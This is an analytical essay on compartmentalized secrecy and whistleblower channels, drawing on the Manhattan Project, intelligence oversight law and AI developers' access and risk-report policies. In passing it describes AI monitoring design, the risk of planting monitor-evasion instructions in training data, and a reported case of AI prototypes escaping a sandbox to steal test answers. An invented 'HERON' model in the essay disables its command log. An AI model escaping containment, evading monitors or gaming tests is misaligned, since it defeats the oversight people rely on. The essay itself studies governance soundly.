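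The second point has some merit. The panel had told the government's advisory committee that scientists disagreed, and fairly described their range of views, before siding with direct military use. Ralph Bard, a navy official who dissented on that committee, even got a meeting with Truman. Gest doubts that the petition would have changed the decision, and Szilard never expected it to. The episode is therefore good evidence that officials blocked a channel for dissent, but not that the war would have ended differently if they had left it open.

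When Szilard tried to publish the petition after the war, Groves's office told him to treat it as secret. Szilard asked for a written reason and, as he remembered it, the officer who replied could only guess that Groves feared readers would infer dissension in the project. This is weak evidence of Groves's motive, but the petition remained classified until 1958. In another letter, Nichols reminded Szilard that the Espionage Act still applied and that "loose talk and speculation" had to be controlled.

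The evidence for the Franck Report is firmer because the censors' changes survive. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) compared the original with the version that the Army allowed Rabinowitch to publish in 1946. Some cuts were technical, such as references to thorium, a possible source of bomb material that Groves was secretly trying to buy up. Others were purely political. The censors deleted a sentence saying that the way America first revealed the bomb might be of fateful importance. They obscured another line even more heavily, but Wellerstein later made it out in the original. It expressed a fear that other countries might come to see America as a new Germany. An AI company that removes a monitor's design from an incident report could just as easily remove its staff's objections at the same time.

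Groves also went after Szilard personally. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Groves drafted a letter in October 1942 asking for Szilard to be interned as an enemy alien, and kept him under surveillance even after security officials recommended stopping because they had found nothing. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* reproduces a letter that Groves sent while the petition was circulating, asking Winston Churchill's science adviser about a 1943 meeting with Szilard. Evidence that Szilard had revealed secrets at that meeting could have supported an Espionage Act charge. The investigation began well before the petition, so Groves did not invent his suspicions to punish Szilard for it. But by 1945 he was using a security investigation against a man whose main offence was disagreeing with him.

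Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition, found two Army lists that marked the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the dates they left the project. Dannen infers that the Army used the lists to retaliate against the signers, which is plausible, but the lists alone do not prove it.

The petition's route is the part of this history that could most easily recur at an AI company. The scientists had to send it through the managers they disagreed with, who could delay it, summarise it or leave it in a file. But Truman and Stimson already knew roughly what the bomb would do, and the scientists mostly disagreed with them about whether to use it. An AI researcher may know something about a model that the company's leaders do not, in which case blocking her warning could do more harm than blocking the petition. She is also freer to resign than Szilard was, because she works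 for a private company in peacetime, although she may lose shares if she does.

### Sending a secret complaint to someone cleared to read it

A complaint about secret work needs a recipient who is allowed to know about that work. Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that mail censors at Los Alamos let staff complain to their senators about how the place was run. But officials had told only a handful of senators about the bomb, so a scientist writing to any other senator could not lawfully explain what was wrong.

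The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gave employees and contractors of the intelligence agencies a way to report an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse involving classified information, to Congress. The employee or contractor first takes the complaint to an inspector general, an official who investigates the agency with some independence from its management. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If it does not, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first notify the agency's head and follow instructions on how to contact them securely.

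The act excludes differences of opinion about public policy, so Szilard's petition would probably not have qualified. It also did not forbid retaliation. President Obama forbade it in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, which also covers decisions about security clearances. An agency can end an intelligence officer's career by withdrawing her clearance, even if it doesn't dismiss her. Under the directive, an employee who has exhausted the agency's own review can ask for a panel of three inspectors general, but the panel can only recommend a remedy. Contractors had little protection from being fired for a complaint until Congress extended the law to them in 2018.

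The route to Congress failed publicly in 2019. An intelligence officer complained that President Trump was using his office to seek Ukraine's help in the 2020 election. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and urgent. But Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, did not send it to Congress within seven days. Justice Department lawyers had advised him that he did not have to, because the president's conduct was not an intelligence activity under his authority. This argument was about the scope of the law and had little to do with the secrecy of the material. Atkinson told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its contents, and they received it about three weeks late, after a public dispute. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

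Protection from retaliation has a discouraging record too. In 2018 the Daily Beast reported on an unfinished review by the inspector general's office, which covered 190 reprisal claims at six agencies. The agencies had found in favour of the whistleblower in only one case, which took 742 days. Some of the other claims were surely weak, and the low success rate does not show how many. But an employee deciding whether to speak up would have little reason to rely on the process.

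An AI company could copy the deadlines. Atkinson's case suggests that someone outside management should also be able to tell the board that a complaint exists, even if management is still arguing about who may read it. That person would need access to every compartment, or at least need to know which compartments exist. This can be hard to arrange. In a 1977 critique of its own codeword compartments, the CIA called the system anarchic and listed lack of central control and fragmented intelligence among its problems.

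The comparison between government programmes and AI companies is weaker where it depends on institutions that companies lack. The inspector general, the committees and the employee all work within one government, which has a common system for deciding who may see secrets. An AI company shares no such system with outsiders and has no inspector general whom Congress can question. Its secrets are commercial as well as national, so it can object that an outside recipient might later work for a competitor, which is rarely a concern when a CIA officer writes to a congressional committee.

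### Insider-threat programmes and whistleblowers

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. President Obama responded the next year with Executive Order 13587, which required agencies that handle classified information on computers to set up insider-threat programmes. The order barred these programmes from trying to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

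That instruction is sensible but hard to follow, because monitoring software generally has to collect a message before anyone can tell whether it is a protected disclosure. In March 2014 Charles McCullough, Atkinson's predecessor, told Congress in letters that CIA staff doing routine counterintelligence monitoring had read emails between congressional staff and the official who handled whistleblowing for the intelligence agencies, including some about pending complaints. McCullough worried that such monitoring could compromise whistleblowers' confidentiality and discourage others from coming forward, though he did not accuse the CIA of targeting whistleblowers. The letters remained classified until 2018, when Senator Chuck Grassley obtained their release after years of asking.

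In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined six parts of the Defense Department and found that only three had established a baseline of normal computer activity. Without a baseline, a monitoring programme would have difficulty telling a spy from someone whose duties have changed or, at an AI developer, from a safety researcher who has started asking about other people's projects.

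A company could write the same exclusion into its own programme and, preferably, also give staff a reporting channel that its security team does not monitor. The SL5 draft would need such an exclusion because it warns about disgruntled staff. But the government's exclusion rests on laws that define which disclosures are protected, while a company could write its own, narrower definition. Its security team may also answer to the executive the complaint is about. The CIA's monitoring came to light because an inspector general outside the CIA had a duty to tell Congress.

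### Checking security changes for harm to safety

Secrecy in the Manhattan Project also endangered the people who kept it. Workers at Oak Ridge handled enriched uranium without knowing how it could start a chain reaction. The officers in charge knew roughly how much they would need for a bomb, but did not realise that a much smaller amount could be dangerous in water. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, went to explain the danger. *Process Wednesday* (Chemjobber, 2013) quotes his account, in which he said that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there were "fully informed as to how it works". The Army gave way. Avoiding an accident was part of the workers' job, so they had needed this information from the start. The story is Feynman's own and he told it often, but the physics is sound.

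Civil nuclear power has a standing rule for conflicts between safety and security. It dates from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009), which made permanent many of the security measures that the regulator had ordered after the attacks of September 11 and added some new ones. Under the rule, *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 73.58), an operator must assess and manage possible harm to both safety and security before changing the plant or its security. The text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, expressly includes changes to access restrictions. An operator who finds a conflict must tell the appropriate staff and take measures to compensate.

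Locks meant to delay saboteurs can also delay operators in an emergency, as an accident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in June 1985 illustrates. The plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, and operators had to run to locked rooms to restart pumps by hand. They succeeded within minutes, but federal investigators noted that locked doors and valves could have seriously hampered them. A measure as simple as giving operators keys may compensate for this risk.

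The equivalent at an AI company would be a short assessment before anyone creates a compartment or shortens an access list. Whoever drew up the HERON list would have had to record that it left out several members of the safety committee and the colleague who studied models that evade monitoring. The company could then add them to the list, or name someone already on it to do the checks they would have done. The rule also covers expanded access, so a safety team that wanted more access would have to consider what a thief could do with it.

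This would be harder to do well for a model than for a reactor. Engineers know which valves an operator must reach in an emergency, so they can check whether a new door is in the way, but nobody can list in advance every employee who might recognise a strange result. A nuclear operator also needs a licence from a regulator that can inspect its assessments, while an AI company would be checking its own. Nuclear operators also risk less by sharing what they learn, because they do not compete by keeping their reactor designs secret from one another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed in June 2026 to move away from prescriptive security rules. Operators would have more freedom to choose their security measures, which makes it more important that someone checks how each measure affects safety.

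## Written access rules at AI developers

AI companies mostly write their own access rules and decide how much of them to publish and when to change them. Anthropic has published successive versions of its policy since 2023, usually with a note on what changed and why, so its rules are the easiest to track over time.

Published rules are promises or descriptions, and a company's practice may differ from them. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and found that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late and had run some of the tests without some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but outsiders would probably not have known about them if it had not disclosed them. A company may also follow a rule that it has never published, so a rule's absence from its documents does not prove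 that the company lacks it.

### Limits on access at Anthropic

In October 2024, Anthropic also described the security it planned for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the safeguards it then required for its more dangerous models. The plan was non-binding, though many of the measures were already in place. Staff clearance levels and role-specific permissions would govern access to model weights and to training techniques and settings. Compartments, tiered by type of asset, would limit how much a single break-in or dishonest employee could reach. Researchers would get tools that worked without direct access to the weights, and the security team would plant fake weights as bait for thieves.

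Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists ten notable controls that protect model weights. A second employee must approve any request for access to them. People with privileged access to cloud systems must log in again every hour, and only approved devices and software will work. Other controls limit how fast data can leave sensitive systems and reject commands from unfamiliar network locations.

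Nearly all of these controls apply to machines and credentials, and none mainly governs who may read a test result. The list omits the clearance levels and compartments in the 2024 plan. Anthropic evidently has some kind of clearances, since its later policy refers to them, but the list does not show how finely the company divides access to its other secrets.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of its Mythos Preview model, repeats the ten controls. In both documents, Anthropic redacted text attached to the two-person rule, citing public safety in February and intellectual property in April. The hidden text may have changed, or the same passage may be sensitive for both reasons, but readers of the public versions cannot tell. Anthropic issued another *Risk Report* in August, so the list may have changed since.

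The April assessment also gives a good reason to keep some safety information from most staff. Anthropic's monitoring relies partly on its models not knowing how it works. Someone who knew the details could plant instructions for evading the monitors in a future model's training data, though Anthropic thought this very unlikely.

Compartments can also protect people from the company's own models and managers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, recommends that developers compartmentalize their systems so that highly trusted models have fewer chances to commit sabotage. Once AI can automate most AI research, it recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing its models. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them unilaterally. They do show that a company can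 restrict access to a model without restricting access to evidence about it, for example by stopping its chief executive from using an unguarded model while still showing the board the model's test results.

### Insiders outside the ASL-3 standard

Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard required protection against insiders, with one explicit exception for highly sophisticated employees who were working for a foreign state or had been compromised by one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) then widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders. According to that document, all of Anthropic's models were still under the lower ASL-2 standard at the time.

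The company gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers the standard addressed. For weapons, it worried mainly about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, which reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft. It also thought the relatively few employees who could steal a model would not change the risk much. For automated AI research, it worried mainly about a model sabotaging the company from inside, which does not require stealing the weights.

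The argument about sabotage is sound but limited. The argument about weapons is weaker, because a single thief who published the weights would give everyone a model whose safeguards they could remove. A company cannot recall published weights the way it can fix a jailbreak. Anthropic could reply, probably correctly, that few employees would steal and publish the weights, but RAND includes disgruntled employees among the attackers that a company at SL3 should stop.

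In the February *Risk Report*, Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The term therefore has little to do with skill, and an engineer qualifies once she has permission to request access. In 2025 Anthropic left such insiders out of the standard on the grounds that the dangers did not warrant protection against them. In 2026 it added that this protection would take more investment in security than it had yet achieved.

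Despite the exception, Anthropic requires a second person to approve insiders' access and uses software to monitor for unusual activity. But the company accepts some risk from everyone who can ask for the weights, so it would have trouble citing theft as a reason to keep test results from a trustee.

Anthropic is unlikely to adopt the sealed enclaves in the SL5 draft soon. In a May 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic said it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. It postponed the first phase of its more ambitious security projects from May to September to work on ordinary improvements, most of which it aims to finish by July 2027.

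### Records that auditors could use

One of the roadmap's goals is an "eyes on everything" state by January 1, 2027. Anthropic would keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. As a form of safety oversight, the AI would also search the same records for training that departed from the company's constitution, its public statement of how its models should behave.

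In the HERON case, an internal auditor could use such records to find out who had shortened the safety committee's memo and which compartments existed. Neither the roadmap nor the RSP specifies whether auditors, directors or trustees may search the records. Anthropic plans to publish noteworthy findings in its Risk Reports and have an outside reviewer examine them, but someone at the company will first decide which findings are noteworthy.

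A smaller system already works partly this way. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* describes a Claude model that checks the work of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, for more than 90% of employees. The model examines at least a tenth of the tool's code edits and commands and flags about 10,000 cases a week. A second model removes common false alarms, and software summarises the rest. A safety researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. In one test on 187 artificial transcripts of subtle attacks, the checker caught 91%.

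The system helps because its records reach someone who studies misbehaving models, while the company's security monitoring mainly looks for hackers and malicious employees. But one researcher reading 20 transcripts depends heavily on the models that chose and summarised the material. If those models shared a blind spot with the model they were checking, more records would not help much, and the researcher would need to read some unflagged transcripts.

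Central records also carry risks. A thief who broke in would find material from many compartments in one place. An employee gathering evidence for a complaint would leave a trail of searches, and an AI monitoring insiders for worrying behaviour might report her to the people she was complaining about. The company could let auditors search the records without going through the security team, and could send any alert about a possible complainant to someone outside management. It would also need to log the auditors' searches, since an auditor who can see into every compartment is an attractive target for a spy.

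Anthropic does not monitor all use of its models. A fairly small minority of employees opted out of the Claude Code checks, some because they handle users' private data. In February the company was also not monitoring use of Claude Gov, its version for national security work. Users of Claude Gov need at least a Secret clearance and work on government-accredited networks. Anthropic had tested the version based on Sonnet 4.5 and found that it behaved roughly like the ordinary model, but listed the behaviour of the other Claude Gov versions as unknown.

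### Who reads the full Risk Report

Anthropic has let staff read the text it redacts from its public risk assessments since before it had formal Risk Reports. For its *2025 pilot risk report*, it showed all the redacted text to METR, an internal group called the Stress-Testing Team, and technical employees more broadly, and asked METR and the team whether the redactions were appropriate. When Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its Opus 4.6 model in February 2026, it gave the same groups of staff access and asked all internal and external reviewers to comment on the redactions.

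Version 3.0 of the RSP, also from February 2026, made this practice a rule by requiring that unredacted Risk Reports go to all "regular-clearance" staff. The policy does not define the term, which presumably covers most employees but might exclude contractors, new recruits or non-technical staff.

Anthropic narrowed the rule in July. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees must receive the full text, while the rest of the regular-clearance staff receive a version with minimal redactions. The company explained that some information might be important to its risk assessment yet so sensitive that it needed "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grew. Regular clearance is therefore no longer enough to see some information. Anthropic could be restricting access to it through a higher clearance, a set of compartments or a mailing list.

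| Reader | What the July 2026 policy provides |
|---|---|
| At least 200 employees | The full report |
| Other regular-clearance staff | A version with minimal redactions |
| Outside reviewers, when Anthropic uses them | Everything except what it must withhold for legal reasons, though each reviewer may get only some sections |
| Directors and trustees | The report, management's decision and internal feedback, once management has approved the report |
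| The public | A redacted version, with a notice of each redaction |

The earlier calculation, which uses invented numbers, supports the July change. Sharing a report with 200 people instead of 2,000 lowers the chance of at least one leak from 86% to 18%, and 200 people who judge independently still produce a warning 98% of the time. RAND would give access to the weights to far fewer than 200 people.

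The policy sets a minimum of 200 readers for the report but has no rule about who they are, which matters more than the number. Management could choose the safety researchers best able to find a flaw in the report, or senior people who had already agreed to its conclusions. The minimum also doesn't change with the size of the company, so it would be 20% of staff at a company of 1,000 people but only 4% at a company of 5,000.

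Staff outside the 200 may find it hard to tell what has been removed from the version they read. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction in the public version and usually to give a brief reason. It makes no similar promise for the staff version, though it aims to keep those redactions to a minimum. An employee could read a paragraph about a model's behaviour without knowing that a sentence had been removed from it. Anthropic could extend the promise to staff with almost no loss of confidentiality, because a notice can show that something is missing without revealing what it is.

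The policy also expects the 200 to raise concerns if they think the redactions prevent outsiders from judging the risk. They can do this properly only because they have the full text.

Outside reviewers may see more than most employees. Anthropic says it would not withhold material from them merely because it was sensitive or might leak. Since July, it has been able to split a report among several reviewers, as long as each part goes to at least one of them. Specialists may well judge their parts better than one generalist could judge the whole, but splitting a report, like compartmentalization within a company, can separate facts that reveal a danger only when read together.

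Abdullahi (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers had received the same level of access to internal systems as employees. Anthropic's employees have different levels of access, so this description alone does not establish how much METR could see.

### What Anthropic's directors and trustees receive

Anthropic's directors and trustees usually receive a Risk Report after the main decision. The company's experts draft it and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They promptly send the report, the internal criticism and their decision to the board and the LTBT. Including the criticism is sensible because it lets dissenting staff reach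 the board without relying on a manager's summary, provided that management passes on their comments in full.

The order changes if Anthropic wants to go ahead largely because competitors' models are already creating similar risks. In that case, the board and the trustees must approve the report themselves. A company under commercial pressure would find this argument the most tempting, so it makes sense to require a second decision here.

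Version 3.2, from April 2026, allowed the LTBT to request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. The LTBT must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, and the result may be public or private. Version 3.2 also entitled the LTBT to regular briefings, which under the current policy cover model training, tests of capabilities, safeguards and risk analyses.

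These powers partly address an earlier criticism. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcomed the new reports but objected that the company set its own goals, judged its own progress and decided what to redact. At the time, the policy required an outside review only when a report was heavily redacted and covered a model that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. Trustees can now ask for a review even when those conditions aren't met. They can also approve a reviewer who has technical knowledge they may lack.

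The trustees still have to know what to ask about. A Risk Report must cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that it poses significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, or if it does large-scale research without human involvement. HERON, which repairs some of the company's software, might not meet either condition. The trustees could hear about it in a briefing, but management prepares the briefings.

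An employee who wants to see more has even less power. The policy does not name anyone who can overrule a refusal of access. She could report a breach if the company gave the full report to fewer than 200 people, but not if it left her out of the 200. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and shares responsibility for approving the report. She would do better if she could appeal to someone who had no part in writing or approving the report.

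The policy can also change quickly. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle. Less than five months after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic openly replaced the promise of full reports for all regular-clearance staff and explained why. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the LTBT, which has no veto under the policy.

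### OpenAI and other developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as rewritten in April 2025, has a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group review test results and safeguards and make recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and of the group's recommendation, although OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive information. The board's Safety and Security Committee can require reports from management, and the board can reverse management's decisions. OpenAI also said in a 2024 account of its security that access to stored research weights needed approval from more than one person.

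| Question | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may touch the weights? | Staff whose request a second employee approves | Staff whose request more than one person approves |
| Who sees the full risk findings? | At least 200 employees | The Safety Advisory Group; other staff can ask for a summary |
| What does the board receive? | The Risk Report, internal criticism and management's decision | Whatever reports its safety committee requires |
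| Who can overrule a refusal of access? | Nobody named for employees; trustees can send a report to an outside reviewer | The board's committee can require information from management |

The two companies protect weights in much the same way, but they differ in how staff learn about risk. Anthropic sends its reports to staff, so an employee may come across a problem she had never thought about. An OpenAI employee has to ask, so she must already know there is something to ask about. That is a serious obstacle if the model is in one of OpenAI's closed projects, which the company calls tents. However, OpenAI's framework gives the board's committee a clearer right to demand information than Anthropic's policy gives its directors. Directors can usually demand information from management anyway, but a written right makes it more awkward for management to refuse.

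The 2025 frameworks of four other developers deal more with securing models and approving their use than with which staff may see the findings. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, recommends stronger security, based on RAND's levels, for models with more dangerous capabilities. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* aims to prevent motivated non-state actors from stealing critical information about its models. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, executive officers or their delegates receive assessments of a model and decide whether to deploy it. Any of these companies may have changed its rules since, as Anthropic did several times in the first seven months of 2026.

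Meta's February 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* ties access most directly to a model's risk level. If a model reached the highest level, Meta would stop developing it and let only a small number of experts use it. This restriction makes sense as protection against theft and misuse, but it would also leave very few people able to challenge those experts if they later decided that the model had become safe enough to continue developing.

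## Closed projects and leak investigations as staff and press describe them

Most public information about how closed projects work comes from journalists quoting unnamed people, and most of it concerns OpenAI. These accounts are better evidence of how secrecy affected daily work than of why managers chose it.

### Tents at OpenAI

The best-known closed project produced OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, first released in September 2024. Staff called the project Q* and later Strawberry. Two months before the release, Reuters' *OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) reported that the project's workings were "a tightly kept secret even within OpenAI", citing one person familiar with it.

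OpenAI seems to have kept Strawberry's method more secret than its aim. Reuters had seen an internal document that described what OpenAI wanted Strawberry to do, such as browse the web by itself for research, but not how the method worked. OpenAI also showed staff a reasoning project at a company-wide meeting that July, though Reuters could not establish whether it was Strawberry. Four people said OpenAI had been hinting to developers and others outside the company that technology with much better reasoning was close.

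An outline of the method leaked anyway. A source told Reuters that it resembled a technique published at Stanford in 2022, in which a model creates its own training data. That would have given a competitor a useful hint, but not enough detail to reproduce the method.

In July 2025 the Financial Times described the system behind this secrecy, which OpenAI calls "information tenting". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarises the account, which relied on unnamed people close to the company. Only staff OpenAI had cleared for a project could see its code and data. McKay adds in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only people cleared for o1 could discuss it in shared office space.

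"You either had everything or nothing," one insider told the Financial Times about access to information at OpenAI. That rule is awkward for oversight, because a reviewer who needs only the test results must either receive the training method as well or get neither. The same person said that OpenAI had since begun giving more people the information they needed without giving them access to other things. This is closer to the arrangement in which many people see test results and few can access the weights. Someone still decides what each person needs, and the press accounts do not establish who.

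According to these accounts, OpenAI began tightening security in 2024 and sped up after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training that model on ChatGPT's answers. Tents do little to prevent this kind of distillation, since a distiller can use ChatGPT as an ordinary customer, but they make it harder for an employee to take an unpublished method. The tent around o1 also came before DeepSeek's release, so it is much better explained as a way to protect the method than as a way to prevent distillation. OpenAI said the changes were not a response to any specific incident, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying*. A spokesperson quoted in City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* said only that the company was investing heavily in security and privacy.

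Calvin French-Owen, an engineer at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, wrote a blog post about working there under his own name. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* draws on that post. He said the company's messaging system, Slack, had separate workspaces with different levels of permission. He also said he regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company announced it to staff.

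Some of what French-Owen described would leave people uninformed even without tents. The company grew from a little over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 while he was there, and after a year he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of Codex, its coding tool, existed before the company settled on a launch. A safety reviewer could easily miss such a project because nobody thought to tell her. The growth also strengthens the case for tents, since a company cannot know much about thousands of people it has just hired.

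### Whether safety staff were inside the o1 project

No known public account establishes which safety staff OpenAI let into the o1 project, or when. Staff who joined early could have influenced how the company trained the model, while those who joined just before release could mostly have tested what others had built.

In its system card for o1, a published report on the model's risks and testing, OpenAI said that outside testers had access to various versions of the model from early August to mid-September 2024. People inside the company had regarded Q* as a breakthrough since at least late 2023. Outside testers therefore seem to have gained access many months after OpenAI knew it had something important, although the versions they received were at different stages of training. Internal safety staff may have had access much earlier. The system card shows that somebody tested the model for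 danger before release, but this could have happened whether OpenAI let many employees into the project or very few.

The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company has since moved that team's work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build the systems. This could help with closed projects, because an analyst who belongs to a project presumably has access from the start. The article also points out that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them. But an analyst inside one project may lose sight of the others, so OpenAI would still need someone who could compare projects. She may also depend for promotion on the people whose work she assesses.

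OpenAI's restriction of an unreleased research prototype in July 2026 raises a similar difficulty. The company disclosed that the prototype and another of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes OpenAI's statement that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted [the prototype] from research access".

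Security is a good reason to restrict access to a model that has just hacked another company, but safety researchers would also want to study that model most. They could learn a good deal from the records of the incident, but someone would need to run the model to find out how often it would do the same thing again. OpenAI's statement leaves open whether safety researchers could get an exception. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Nothing public indicates that tents caused the delay.

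### A ChatGPT that searches for leakers

In February 2026 the technology news site The Information reported, relying on one unnamed source, that OpenAI uses a custom version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of news stories (Palazzolo, *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team feeds the text of a story into the tool, which can search internal documents, Slack and email. It then finds files and channels containing the published information and shows who had access to them.

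A single anonymous source is weak evidence, but the method is technically quite ordinary. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that searches Slack messages and documents and could be used this way. Slack would give the agent an unusually complete record. French-Owen wrote that he received about ten emails in his whole time at the company because everything ran on Slack. Former employees told Palazzolo much the same for *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*.

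The Decoder's account includes no reply from OpenAI, and nobody is publicly known to have been identified with the tool. In 2024, OpenAI dismissed researchers over alleged leaks, but no public evidence connects those dismissals with the tool.

Suppose a newspaper reports that the model in the invented HERON case switched off its command log in 9 of 300 tests. The table compares HERON's 60-person compartment with a project open to all staff, assuming a company of 3,000 people. All the numbers are invented.

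| People who remain possible sources | Project open to all staff | Compartment of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Had permission to see the finding | 3,000 | 60 |
| Opened a file or channel that contained it | 400 | 14 |
| Opened it in the week before the story | 90 | 5 |

In the open project, hundreds of people read the finding out of curiosity, which makes the source somewhat harder to identify. An investigator can hardly question even 90 people without attracting attention. In the compartment, only five people could be the source, and a few conversations or a look at their messages might reveal which one it was.

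A strict compartment also narrows the search for a leaker in other ways. In an open project, someone might have heard the finding at lunch, which leaves no record. This is less likely if nobody may discuss the project in shared space, so the access records are a better guide to who knew. Investigators can also compare a story with different versions of a document. If the story included the figure of 9 in 300, its source was more likely someone with the full text than a committee member whose memo left the figure out.

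People with access to several compartments are the easiest to identify if they leak. If a second compartment had 80 members and managers had filled both lists at random, fewer than two people, on average, would belong to both. They would be the obvious suspects if a story combined HERON's behaviour with a secret weakness in the company's monitoring. They are also the people best placed to see that the combination is dangerous.

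The search can easily suggest the wrong person. A safety researcher may open every incident report because that is her job. If ten stories about incidents appear in a year, the records will show she had access to the facts behind all ten, while each real source may show up for only one. A tool that ranked people by how often they showed up would put her first, even if she had never spoken to a reporter.

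The search also cannot by itself distinguish a whistleblower from a leaker. One HERON employee might tell a reporter about the log to show off, while another, who opened the same file that week, reports it in confidence to a regulator. If the story appears, the tool will list both. It can match published facts to files and files to people, but access records do not show why someone opened a file or whom they later told. To separate the two, an investigator would have to read their messages or question them. That could reveal who had gone to the regulator and undo the anonymity that some laws give employees who report a danger.

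Unlike the CIA staff who came across whistleblowers' emails during routine monitoring, a company investigating a leak to the press starts from a published story, so someone can check whether the story describes a danger or wrongdoing before the search begins. If a story were mainly about a danger, as one about HERON's log would be, the company could require approval from someone outside management before searching for its source. The 2024 Reuters report on Strawberry was mainly about a product and a training method. Many stories would contain both kinds of information, and the security team should not be the one to classify them. There is no public evidence on whether OpenAI has such a rule.

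Even an ineffective tool could discourage people from speaking. An employee who has read about the tool may hesitate to open an incident report or ask a colleague on Slack whether a test result looks worrying. Nobody has published a measurement of this effect at OpenAI.

### Publication limits at Google DeepMind

The main press account of tighter secrecy at Google DeepMind concerns what its researchers may publish, not what they may see inside the company. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that DeepMind was vetting research papers more strictly, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals and that some papers had to wait six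 months.

A six-month wait makes sense for a paper on a valuable training method, since rivals could use the method at once. Some of the other decisions the scientists described are harder to defend. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back work in which Google's own models performed poorly and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Reputation and relations with a competitor are more likely reasons than security, although a paper that explained how to exploit a weakness could justify some delay.

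These limits on publication affect internal oversight only indirectly, since a DeepMind researcher may still be able to show a colleague a poor result that she cannot publish. But publication is also a legitimate way for staff to show findings to people their managers did not choose. If several managers must approve a paper, a researcher who disagrees with them loses that route, and her remaining ways of reaching outsiders look more like leaking.

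The accounts of OpenAI and DeepMind do not show what daily practice is like at Meta, xAI or Anthropic, and Anthropic's published rules do not show how its employees experience them.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI developers published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It warned that AI systems could soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" such development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

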